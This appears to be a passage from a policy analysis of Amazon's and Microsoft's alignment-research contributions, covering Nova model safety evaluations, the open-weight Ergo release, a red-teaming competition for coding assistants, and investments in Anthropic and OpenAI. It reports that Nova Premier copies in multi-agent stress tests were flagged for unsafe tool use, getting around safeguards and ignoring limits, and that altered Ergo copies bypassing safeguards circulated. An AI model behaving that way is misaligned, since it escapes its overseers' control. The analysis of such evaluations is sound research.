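*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) tested what was then Amazon's most capable model against the three thresholds. Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the testing on a newer model that reasons before answering. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, and those of an older model, Nova Pro.

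| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Fixing virology experiments (VCT) | 15 | 30 | 29 |
| Hacking challenges, with guidance (Cybench) | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

The models improved most at practical laboratory work. Both newer models outscored expert virologists, who average 22.1 percent on the virology test even with internet access. These results make the biological threshold look closer than the verdict of "safe" suggests, though they don't show that the models could guide a novice through making a weapon, which also takes materials and manual skill.

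Amazon hired an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to look more closely at biology. Nemesys put 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems to Nova Premier, and three experts scored each answer blind for accuracy, completeness and safety. The model refused 17 percent of the questions and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold.

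Nova Premier passed because the threshold measures how much a model can help an attacker, not how often it refuses. Amazon deserves credit for publishing such a poor refusal record. But the paper cites the model's "policy-tuned refusal behaviour" as one reason it is safe to release, even though that behaviour had failed on most of the questions the experts considered clearly off limits.

The cybersecurity results have a different problem, which is that they may understate what the model can do. Nova Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more hacking challenges. Krishna and colleagues attribute several of the failures to safety training or content filters, which in one case blocked the model before it could write a working attack. If they are right, the test didn't measure the most the model could do, which is the stated purpose of a maximal capability evaluation.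 Someone who got around the filters might do better with the model than the scores suggest.

METR raised the same concern about the tests of automated research, that safeguards might have hidden what the model could do. It read the transcripts of Nova Premier's attempts at six machine-learning engineering tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than a reference solution. In one task, the model had to repair a damaged neural network. It worked out the network's structure from error messages, but then submitted a version that wouldn't run. METR judged that the model was below the threshold and that better prompting or modest retraining probably wouldn't change this. However, because filters had been active in some other tests, METR recommended repeating those with the safeguards switched off.

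Those other tests are the closest Amazon came to studying misalignment. Several copies of a model worked together or competed on a research project in a simulated workplace, while another AI system designed situations that might cause them to misbehave. Other models then scored the copies for using tools unsafely, getting around safeguards and ignoring limits. Over 100 rounds, the scorers flagged 32.2 percent of the Nova Premier copies, compared with 17.4 percent of the Nova Pro copies. METR found no sign of sabotage or strategic deception in the logs it saw.

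Amazon responded that none of the flagged behavior crossed a critical threshold. That is true but not very reassuring, because all three thresholds concern dangerous abilities rather than a model's willingness to break rules. Flagged behavior nearly doubled in the more capable model. The paper suggests this happened because a model capable of more complex interactions has more ways to get flagged, but it doesn't test this explanation or compare Nova with other companies' models.

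### Nova 2.0 Lite

The second evaluation was stronger on weapons. Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants and found that Nova 2.0 Lite remained below the overall threshold but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical parts of people's plans for radiological attacks. Amazon responded with better filters and more monitoring of related topics. A safety framework should work this way, with an outsider finding a problem and the company acting on it. But the paper doesn't give the size of the improvement or include a retest of the model with the new filters, so other developers can't tell how worried to be or whether the remedy worked.

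To test the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, Amazon's testers had it attack practice networks, first alone, then with hints, and finally as an assistant to a person. They found only a marginal benefit, in cloud security. METR again agreed that the model was below the threshold for automated research, relying mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also told METR how long it had used the model internally before release. This disclosure helps fill a gap in the framework's coverage of internal use, though the framework doesn't require it.

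The evaluation was weaker on alignment. Krishna and colleagues mention multi-agent stress tests in their introduction but report no results from them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the rise in flagged behavior continued, or whether Amazon followed METR's advice to repeat the tests without filters.

### Ergo

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model for writing software and carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Anyone can download its weights. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo beat every other American open-weight model it tested, including an open version of Meta's Muse Spark, on seven coding benchmarks. Gillin (2026) reports in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Amazon executive Peter DeSantis described Ergo as close to the latest closed models but not quite as good.

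Like Llama, Ergo could be useful to alignment researchers, but its size is an obstacle. Even the smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of the newest data-center chips or eight slightly older ones, according to *Amazon Ergo*, a German guide to the license (Cornelißen, 2026). A well-funded laboratory can manage that, but many university groups can't. They could pay a small fee to use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, but they couldn't examine its internals that way.

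Releasing the weights also removes some of the protections that Amazon relied on for Nova. Filters on Amazon's servers can't screen a copy that runs elsewhere, so safety depends much more on what the model learned in training, and people can undo that training. The license forbids deliberately bypassing Ergo's safeguards, but Cornelißen found altered versions that do so circulating the day after the release. The same rule, read literally, could cause problems for researchers who switch off a model's refusals to study how they work.

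Amazon has committed in its framework to publish information about a frontier model's safety evaluation in connection with the model's launch. Cornelißen's guide, which draws on the license and the model card, covers Amazon's rules for users but mentions no results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Ergo has been out for only a few days, so it is too early to conclude much from this. A full evaluation would be more valuable for Ergo than for Nova, because Amazon can't take back Ergo's weights if it later discovers a danger.

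### The Nova AI Challenge

Amazon also pays outsiders to do research. Its largest well-documented effort is a competition for university teams on the safety of AI coding assistants. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, for which Amazon chose ten teams. Five built assistants meant to help with programming but refuse to write malicious or insecure code. The other five built automated attackers to trick them. The two sides met in a series of tournaments, so each could learn from its opponents and try again.

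The defenders all started from the same small coding model, which Amazon had built for the competition. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that software tools and human experts judged the results, and that assistants lost marks for refusing harmless requests. Without that penalty, a team could have won with an assistant that refused everything. Attackers had to vary their methods. Teams from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue University won the first year.

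In the second year, the assistants had to modify and extend whole web applications over a long conversation, where a series of innocent-looking requests can add up to something harmful. That competition ran from December 2025 to October 2026. Each team received $250,000 and free cloud computing, and ACL's *Call for Proposals* offered a further $700,000 in prizes. Excluding the computing, this totals $3.2 million, about what Amazon plans to spend on capital every eight minutes in 2026.

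The teams must publish their methods, so other companies can use what they learn. But most of the research concerns malicious users and insecure code, the same problems that dominate Meta's free tools. It is relevant to alignment mainly because automated attackers might also find requests that make a model misbehave when nobody intended it to. In its framework, Amazon also mentions other support for outside work, including research awards and centers at the University of Southern California and MIT, and its own staff's publications at safety conferences. It doesn't specify how much money is involved or how much of the work is on alignment.

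### Checking answers against rules

One of Amazon's more original safeguards, Bedrock's Automated Reasoning checks, uses formal logic to catch false statements. A customer supplies a document, such as a parental leave policy, and the system turns it into logical rules that the customer can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question, a language model translates the answer into the same logical form, and a separate program checks whether it follows from the rules.

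Suppose the policy gives 12 weeks of leave to anyone who has worked at the company for at least a year. An employee mentions starting eight months ago, and the chatbot answers that the employee is eligible for 12 weeks. The checker finds that someone who started eight months ago can't be eligible under the rule, and it can send the contradiction back to the chatbot for another try. If the employee never mentioned a start date, the answer might be right or wrong, and the checker can identify the missing fact.

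The logical step is far more dependable than asking a second chatbot to judge the answer. The translation is less dependable because a language model may misread the policy or the answer, and the program would then apply valid logic to the wrong input. The method also needs rules that someone can write down. It suits leave policies and insurance claims, but nobody has a complete set of rules for doing what people intend, which is what makes alignment difficult. Amazon sells the feature to businesses for which wrong answers would be expensive, so it has a strong commercial reason to develop it.

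### Transparency

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies, including Amazon, on 100 questions about what they disclose. The questions cover the data and computing behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Amazon scored 39 and Meta 31, both below the average of 41. Meta's score had fallen 29 points in a year, while Amazon's had fallen only a few.

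Amazon got a point for describing how it acquires training data, which includes licensing it, collecting it from the web and generating it with other models. Amazon, Google and OpenAI all got no points for information about their models, such as size and design. The release of Ergo's weights and size would presumably earn Amazon some of those points.

The index is a poor guide to safety research, since a company could disclose everything about a dangerous model. IBM scored highest, with 95, but is not generally regarded as a leader in alignment. The scores are still a reason for caution about Amazon's safety papers, because outsiders who don't know how a company built a model are less likely to spot what its tests missed.

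### Securing the platform

Amazon's best defense is that its part in AI safety is to secure models rather than to do alignment research, as a laboratory does. AWS, its cloud division, runs other developers' models for a huge number of customers. These include the models of Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested. Thieves who stole the weights of one of these models could strip out its safety training, and the developer's alignment research would do nothing to restrain the stolen copy. To guard against theft, Amazon encrypts models, isolates the machines that run them, and restricts and records employees' access.

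AWS also helps test the models it offers. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, its security chief, Amy Herzog, explains that the company's AI red team worked with Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model with advanced hacking skills. When a request triggers those safeguards, an older, less capable model answers instead. Customers who use Fable 5 outside AWS may also benefit from these improvements.

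A cloud provider may also have to choose between safety and its customers' privacy. Many businesses use Bedrock because it keeps their data away from the companies that make the models. In *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, the security analyst firm Securosis accuses AWS of breaking that arrangement when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. The complaint is understandable, but a developer that can't see how people use its model will find it harder to notice misuse or misbehavior by the model.

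The defense is convincing about what Amazon does well, but less so as a reason to leave alignment research to others. Some of the same controls could limit the damage from a misaligned model. But customers already pay AWS for security, so Amazon would supply most of it even if it cared nothing about the wider risk. Security also can't do much about a model that abuses access its users have chosen to give it. Amazon now makes models that could do this, and it promotes Ergo for long tasks with no human input.

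## Whether investing in other laboratories counts as a contribution

Amazon and Microsoft also own large stakes in the laboratories that publish most of the alignment research. Anthropic and OpenAI produced 74 of the 127 publications in the Future of Life Institute's count, and both have raised billions of dollars from the two companies. A defender could therefore argue that Amazon and Microsoft pay specialists to do alignment research. OpenAI argues that frontier laboratories are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires the most capable models and a lot of computing power. If so, a company that is better at building data centers than at studying models might do more good by funding OpenAI's experiments than by running its own.

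### The stakes and their terms

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026 and had to disclose who owned it. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent after the sale and Google 13.4 percent. Amazon had invested about $18 billion. Google had invested about $33 billion, including $10 billion in shares it bought at the offering price.

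Much of Amazon's investment in Anthropic was in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Amazon bought $8 billion of them from 2023 to 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). *What Each Buyer Received* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the notes still outstanding at the offering convert at about $3.37 a share, while the public paid $83. A cap on Amazon's ownership stopped most of them from converting at once. If they all converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of Anthropic. In April 2026 Amazon also invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, which *Anthropic's S-1* (Augment) describes as tied to commercial milestones.

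Microsoft's main stake is in OpenAI. It has committed $13 billion in total, according to a company filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. By March 2026 it had paid $11.8 billion of this and owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to a bubbles.town summary of a later filing. In November 2025 Microsoft also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A year later Microsoft bought $1 billion of shares in Anthropic's public offering, about 0.1 percent of the company.

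Amazon has also invested in both laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, starting with $15 billion and adding the rest once certain conditions were met. At the valuation GeekWire reported, the full sum would buy about 6 percent of OpenAI.

The table compares these investments with what the laboratories have agreed to pay their investors. The figure for OpenAI's payments to Microsoft covers only one quarter and comes from dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German news report.

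| Investor and laboratory | Invested | Share owned | What the laboratory pays the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon in Anthropic | about $18 billion | 14.6% | at least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Google in Anthropic | about $33 billion | 13.4% | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft in Anthropic | up to $5 billion promised in 2025; $1 billion of shares bought in 2026 | 0.1% from the 2026 purchase | at least $47.2 billion by June 2033 |
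| Microsoft in OpenAI | $11.8 billion by March 2026 | about 27% | $10 billion in July–September 2026 |
| Amazon in OpenAI | $15 billion, then $35 billion on conditions | about 6% if it invests the full sum | $138 billion under a multi-year cloud contract |

Meta doesn't appear to have a comparable holding, so the investment argument barely applies to it. Meta was not one of the seven suppliers that bought Anthropic shares alongside the public offering. Its best-known investment in another AI company is the 49 percent of Scale AI that it bought in 2025 for about $14 billion, and Scale AI mainly supplies training data and tests.

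Google's example weakens the argument for the other two investors. Google has put more money into Anthropic than Amazon has and still produced 40 publications of its own in the Institute's count, so owning part of a safety-minded laboratory evidently doesn't prevent a company from running its own research program.

Even a generous method of counting raises Amazon's and Microsoft's totals only modestly. If each investor got credit for a laboratory's publications in proportion to the share it now owns, Amazon would get about 7 of Anthropic's 46 publications, and Microsoft between 7 and 8 of OpenAI's 28. Meta has 9 without any such credit, and Google's total would rise to 46.

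### What the investors were buying

Amazon's stated reason for investing in OpenAI was commercial. Its announcement of the deal quoted Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, as saying he believed OpenAI would be "one of the very big winners". The deal also commits OpenAI to using a large amount of computing capacity based on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip.

The published conditions on the money also concern business. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts that Anthropic filed with American regulators. Amazon's and Google's funding depends on milestones such as the delivery of computing capacity and the growth of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic redacted many of the details, including the revenue targets, so a clause about safety research could in theory be among them. Such a clause would be odd to hide, since disclosing it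 would make both sides look good.

Much of the money returns to the investors as sales. Anthropic must spend at least six times as much with Amazon as Amazon has invested in it. If the reported figure is right, OpenAI paid Microsoft nearly as much in a single quarter as Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by March. Amazon and Microsoft have to build and run data centers to earn these payments, so they are not pure profit. But they show that the investments would make sense for a company with no interest in alignment.

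The investments have also risen greatly in value. Amazon's Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the offering price, roughly nine times what it had invested. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a member contributes by giving up something it could have spent on itself. Amazon took a risk when it bought its first notes in 2023, but it has given up nothing so far.

An investment can still be a contribution if the investor benefits from it, just as a country that builds warships partly to protect its own trade still helps its allies. But these investments would look the same whether Amazon and Microsoft valued alignment research highly or not at all, so we can't use them to judge whether the richest companies are willing to bear its cost.

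### Who decides what the laboratories study

Investors could earn more of the credit if they pressed a laboratory to do alignment research. At Anthropic they have no formal power to do so. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, can generally choose a majority of the board.

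The same arrangement keeps investors from ordering Anthropic to cut unprofitable research. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. By buying shares on these terms, Amazon and Google accepted that some of their money might go to work that earns them nothing. This is a real concession, and probably the best point in favor of the argument. The companies may have given up little, though, because nonvoting shares can also make it easier for a large company to own part of a competitor without alarming regulators. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she ran the US Federal Trade Commission, still objects to the conflicts of interest they create.

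Amazon, Google and Microsoft have informal power over Anthropic because it depends on their chips and on their cloud marketplaces, which accounted for about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about Anthropic in competing products. Any of the three could ask for more alignment research as part of a deal, but the published terms contain no sign that any has.

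Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is larger, at 27 percent, and for years its contract with OpenAI limited the models Microsoft could train itself. But after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation had the power to appoint the company's board, so Microsoft has influence over OpenAI but can't simply set its research budget.

### How much research an investment adds

Even an investor with purely commercial motives might increase the amount of alignment research. Let I be the sum invested and s the fraction of a laboratory's spending that goes to alignment research. If the laboratory spends the new money in the same proportions as the rest, the investment funds s·I of alignment research, which is the most the investor can claim. If other investors would have supplied a fraction d of the money anyway, only s·(1 − d)·I of that research exists because of this investor.

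Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, but the share spent on alignment research and the share other investors would have supplied have to be assumed. If 5 percent goes to alignment, Amazon has funded at most $900 million of alignment research. If other investors would have supplied 80 percent of the money, the additional research falls to $180 million. With the same 80 percent but only 1 percent going to alignment, it would be $36 million.

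The value of d has probably risen over time. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, before chatbots had made AI an obvious way to make money, and few other companies would have risked $1 billion on it. Amazon's early notes were also large for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at only about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. If the laboratories would otherwise have grown more slowly or failed, Microsoft and Amazon deserve much of the credit for whatever research followed those early investments.

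Recent investments are much easier to replace. Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI was part of a $110 billion round, in which SoftBank and Nvidia each put in $30 billion, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Committed $50 Billion to OpenAI*. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 in a round led by the investment firms GIC and Coatue, and the public offering was to bring in another $81.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that even before the offering Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can hire as many alignment researchers as it wants, so another billion from Amazon would hardly affect the number.

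This also suggests that s is lower for a new dollar than for the average dollar. If Anthropic already pays for all the alignment research it wants, new money mostly goes to whatever it is still short of, which is computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company's success depends on getting enough computing power. Some of it will go to alignment experiments, but most will presumably train and run models for customers.

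### The rest of the money

Under these assumptions, 5 percent of the investment pays for alignment research, and the other 95 percent pays for computing, products and making the laboratory's models more capable. This ratio doesn't improve if other investors would have stepped in, because Amazon is then responsible for less of both.

Much of the rest speeds up development of the systems that alignment research is supposed to make safe. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In Gan's model of shared danger, a laboratory that speeds up raises the risk for every other laboratory. An investment could therefore pay for useful alignment research and still leave the world less safe, if the extra speed does more harm than the research does good.

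Supporters of the laboratories would reply that this separation is artificial. Researchers can't study how a very capable model deceives its testers until somebody has built one, so part of the $19 is also a cost of alignment research. Supporters could add that investors might otherwise have put the same money into a less careful laboratory. Both replies have some force, but to count as a contributor on these grounds, Amazon would need to show that Anthropic makes AI development safer overall. That is a much larger claim than the original one, that Amazon has paid for some research, and people who work on AI safety disagree about it.

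### Payments to common funds

A company that wants to pay for alignment research without building more capable models can give to a fund for independent researchers. Nearly all of the gift goes to research, and the company gets no shares in return. Two such funds allow a direct comparison of the companies.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI safety, has run the AI Safety Fund since 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes it as a fund of more than $10 million that began in October 2023. The named backers are the Forum's four founding companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropists and foundations. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum later, are not on the list. The Forum's stated membership criteria include a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute to the Forum, but no minimum spending on research.

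The Forum doesn't say how much each backer gave. If the four companies had given $10 million in equal parts, Microsoft's share would be $2.5 million. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) gives Microsoft's profit for the three months to September as $36.63 billion, so a $2.5 million share would be less than 0.01 percent of that quarter's profit.

The other fund, the Alignment Project, is more useful for this comparison because it pays only for alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, started it in July 2025. The fund offers researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. It began with over £15 million, and the institute later announced another £12 million along with the fund's first 60 grants.

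OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. The UK government says Amazon's cloud division supplied up to £5 million of computing credits. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions Microsoft's support but not its amount or form. If the extra £12 million includes everything the new backers offered, those other than OpenAI gave about £6.4 million between them, and Microsoft's share could be anything up to that.

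| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | a backer; sum not published | a backer; sum and form not published |
| Amazon | not named | up to £5 million in computing credits |
| Meta | not named | apparently not a backer |
| OpenAI | a backer; sum not published | £5.6 million grant |

Computing credits are useful because university researchers often can't afford large experiments. Their cost to Amazon depends on whether it has spare machines. The price of cloud computing includes Amazon's profit, so when machines would otherwise stand idle, £5 million of credits costs it less than £5 million. When machines are scarce, Amazon loses a paying customer for each one it lends to a researcher. Scarcity seems more likely at present. In *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), Jassy says that customers are "gobbling up" new AI capacity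 almost as fast as Amazon installs it.

At full value, the credits are worth about $6.7 million, slightly less than OpenAI's grant, although Amazon is a much larger company than OpenAI. They equal about 0.003 percent of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. For Microsoft, even the highest possible figure would be about 0.005 percent of its planned capital spending. OpenAI's grant was also small relative to the money it raised, at about 0.007 percent of the $110 billion round it announced in the same month as Amazon's investment.

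The investments may well have produced more alignment research than the gifts, because the gifts are so small. If only 0.04 percent of Amazon's $18 billion funded research that would not otherwise have happened, that amount would exceed the full value of its credits. But the exploitation hypothesis is about who bears the cost, and the gifts are better evidence of that because the donors get so little back. Amazon could afford to give far more. One percent of its paper gain on Anthropic would be about $1.4 billion, roughly 40 times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

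## The case that the companies fit the prediction because size means stake

Olson and Zeckhauser count a member as large if it has a large stake, whether or not it is rich. Amazon's gift to the Alignment Project looks small because Amazon is rich, but a rich company can have a small stake. If Meta, Microsoft and Amazon value alignment research less than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do, the theory roughly predicts the current situation, in which the companies with the most to gain pay for the research and richer companies use it for free.

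### The example reversed

In the earlier example, one company valued research at 10·ln(Q) and another valued it at 4·ln(Q). Suppose the first is poor, with 20 units to spend in total, and the second is rich, with 1,000. Each unit of research still costs 1.

The arithmetic is the same as before. The poor company buys 10 units. The rich company uses those 10 for free and buys none itself, because another unit would be worth only 0.4 to it. The poor company spends half its budget on research and has a net gain of 13.0, while the rich company gains 9.2.

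Giving the rich company a budget of a million wouldn't change this result, because budgets don't appear in the calculation. Wealth matters only if it raises the value a company places on the research. In this simple version, the rich company would still buy nothing if it valued research at 9·ln(Q), which is not a trivial stake.

The real companies' stakes probably differ in this way. Anthropic sells little except access to its models, so a disaster involving one of them could end the company. Meta would still have Facebook, Instagram and their advertisers after a similar disaster. Anthropic is also large if size means what its owners could lose. At the offering price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, and nearly all of that value depended on customers trusting its models.

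Being behind the frontier lowers a company's stake further. A method for supervising models more capable than their supervisors is of little immediate use to a company without such models. The leading developers meet new failures first, before anyone has published a remedy. A follower can wait, and by the time its own models have the same problem, someone else may have published a solution.

### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

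Microsoft is the best example, because for years a contract helped keep it away from the frontier. The contract reportedly barred Microsoft from building its own artificial general intelligence (AGI) until 2030 (The Decoder, *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, citing The Information). AGI usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. The contract also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

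On October 28, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement with OpenAI that allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. The agreement still limited Microsoft's computing if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, but the limit was well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Nine days later, Microsoft announced its superintelligence team. The Decoder reports that a second rewrite in 2026 removed the clause that tied Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI and gave Microsoft a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

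The old contract reduced Microsoft's stake by making it largely a user of another company's frontier models. The 2025 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030, or until an expert panel verified AGI if that came sooner. If these include methods for training models to behave well, Microsoft can learn for free from alignment work that OpenAI never publishes. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, a member that receives more for free normally buys less.

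However, the reported restrictions covered AGI and the size of training runs, not alignment research. Microsoft's study of models that recognize tests used open models, which anyone can download. The contract may explain why Microsoft had less reason to do alignment research, but it doesn't show that Microsoft couldn't.

### How far behind the three companies are

The firm Artificial Analysis combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single score, the Intelligence Index. It introduced the current version on October 27 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table lists one strong model from each of five companies. The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026). The score for Gemini 4 Neon comes from the website that published *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026). The scores for Meta and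 DeepSeek come from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Company | Model | Intelligence Index, October–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 33 |

Muse Wonder is 21 points behind the leader, but the table understates Meta's position, since Meta also has a stronger version called Muse Wonder Full. That version scored 56 on the previous version of the index, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. Scores from the two versions of the index aren't comparable, since GPT-6 Astra gained four points from the change and Opus 5.5 gained none. Still, Meta was very close to the frontier for a few weeks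 in October.

Amazon released Ergo on December 1, after these scores. Even Amazon ranks it a little behind the latest closed models. Ergo leads other American open-weight models, but that doesn't put it near the top, because in late October the best open-weight model on the index was 12 points behind the best closed one. Amazon is probably some way behind Meta's best model, but no common test measures the gap.

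Microsoft has been catching up quickly. In October it announced MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). It is a base model, meaning it has learned to predict text but hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into a product. Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026) reports that Suleyman told employees it outperformed the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train.

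His public claim in November was more modest. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Suleyman described this as "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so Microsoft's lead over GPT-4 is slightly larger than GPT-4's was over GPT-3.5. Microsoft is still behind OpenAI's newest models, which score below 0.8.

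Microsoft's finished products are harder to rank. The company says that MAI Code 2, a programming model, reaches 96 percent of Opus 5.5's performance at 5 percent of the cost, but Aleinikov describes a "cliff" in its results on another coding test.

Ranking companies by capability fits the publication record much better than ranking them by wealth. The Future of Life Institute's count of extreme-risk research puts the five companies in the table in the order Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek. Their capability index scores give the same order, so the Spearman correlation is 1. If OpenAI's best model is stronger than Google's, the correlation falls to 0.9, which is still significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test. The correlation between size and publications for the same companies is only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on whether OpenAI or Anthropic counts as larger.

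But that result depends on using Muse Wonder rather than Muse Wonder Full. If Meta ranks second, as it did in mid-October, the correlation falls to 0.6 or 0.7 and is no longer significant. The dates also don't match well, because the scores are from late 2026 and the publications go back to 2023. Alignment research may also improve a company's models, in which case the research would partly explain the capability rather than the reverse.

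### The White House accord

Microsoft and Amazon are not part of the main recent agreement among American AI companies. On September 29, 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but that neither company signed.

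The two companies are therefore also outside the commitments that the signatories made in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors' work itself has no deadline.

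Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have publicly explained why it didn't sign the accord. The list of signatories doesn't fit very well with one explanation a supporter of the stake view might offer, that the accord is for companies at the frontier and these two don't yet see themselves there. Nvidia signed, though its main business is selling chips, while Microsoft was about two weeks from announcing a base model that it considered better than one of OpenAI's. Microsoft's own framework also provides for internal audits and board oversight, so it wouldn't have had to change much to comply. The missing signatures are weak evidence of how much either company values safety, and even weaker evidence about research, which the December commitments don't mention.

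Meta's part in the accord looks more helpful to the stake view, though someone who mainly wanted to avoid regulation could also have acted as Mark Zuckerberg did. He had the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, five months after Meta released its first Muse model and two weeks before it released Muse Wonder. A company with more to lose from an accident might well want common rules. But the accord carries no penalties, and in May, as Semafor reported, Zuckerberg had been among the people who persuaded the White House to postpone an executive order on overseeing powerful models, while OpenAI supported the order.

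### Whether effort rises with stake

The stake view would be more convincing if companies did more alignment research as they approached the frontier. Meta and Microsoft have both moved closer to the frontier recently, so they provide a rough test.

Meta greatly expanded its safety documents when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, having published nothing comparable for Llama. The timing is what the stake view predicts, although legal deadlines were also approaching.

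The research changed much less. If Meta kept up its early 2026 pace all year, it would have about seven publications in the Institute's count, against five in 2024, which is too small an increase to mean much. Then in October, when its models were closest to the frontier, Meta put off the full safety report on Muse Wonder. A paper that Meta began when it released Muse Spark might not be out yet, but a safety report on a finished model doesn't have to wait for new discoveries, so the delay counts somewhat against the view.

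Microsoft is a cleaner test because it didn't have to approach the frontier gradually. A contract limited it until October 2025, when most of the contract's restrictions ended. The change probably had little to do with how much Microsoft cared about alignment, so it helps separate the effect of stake from the effect of a company's attitudes.

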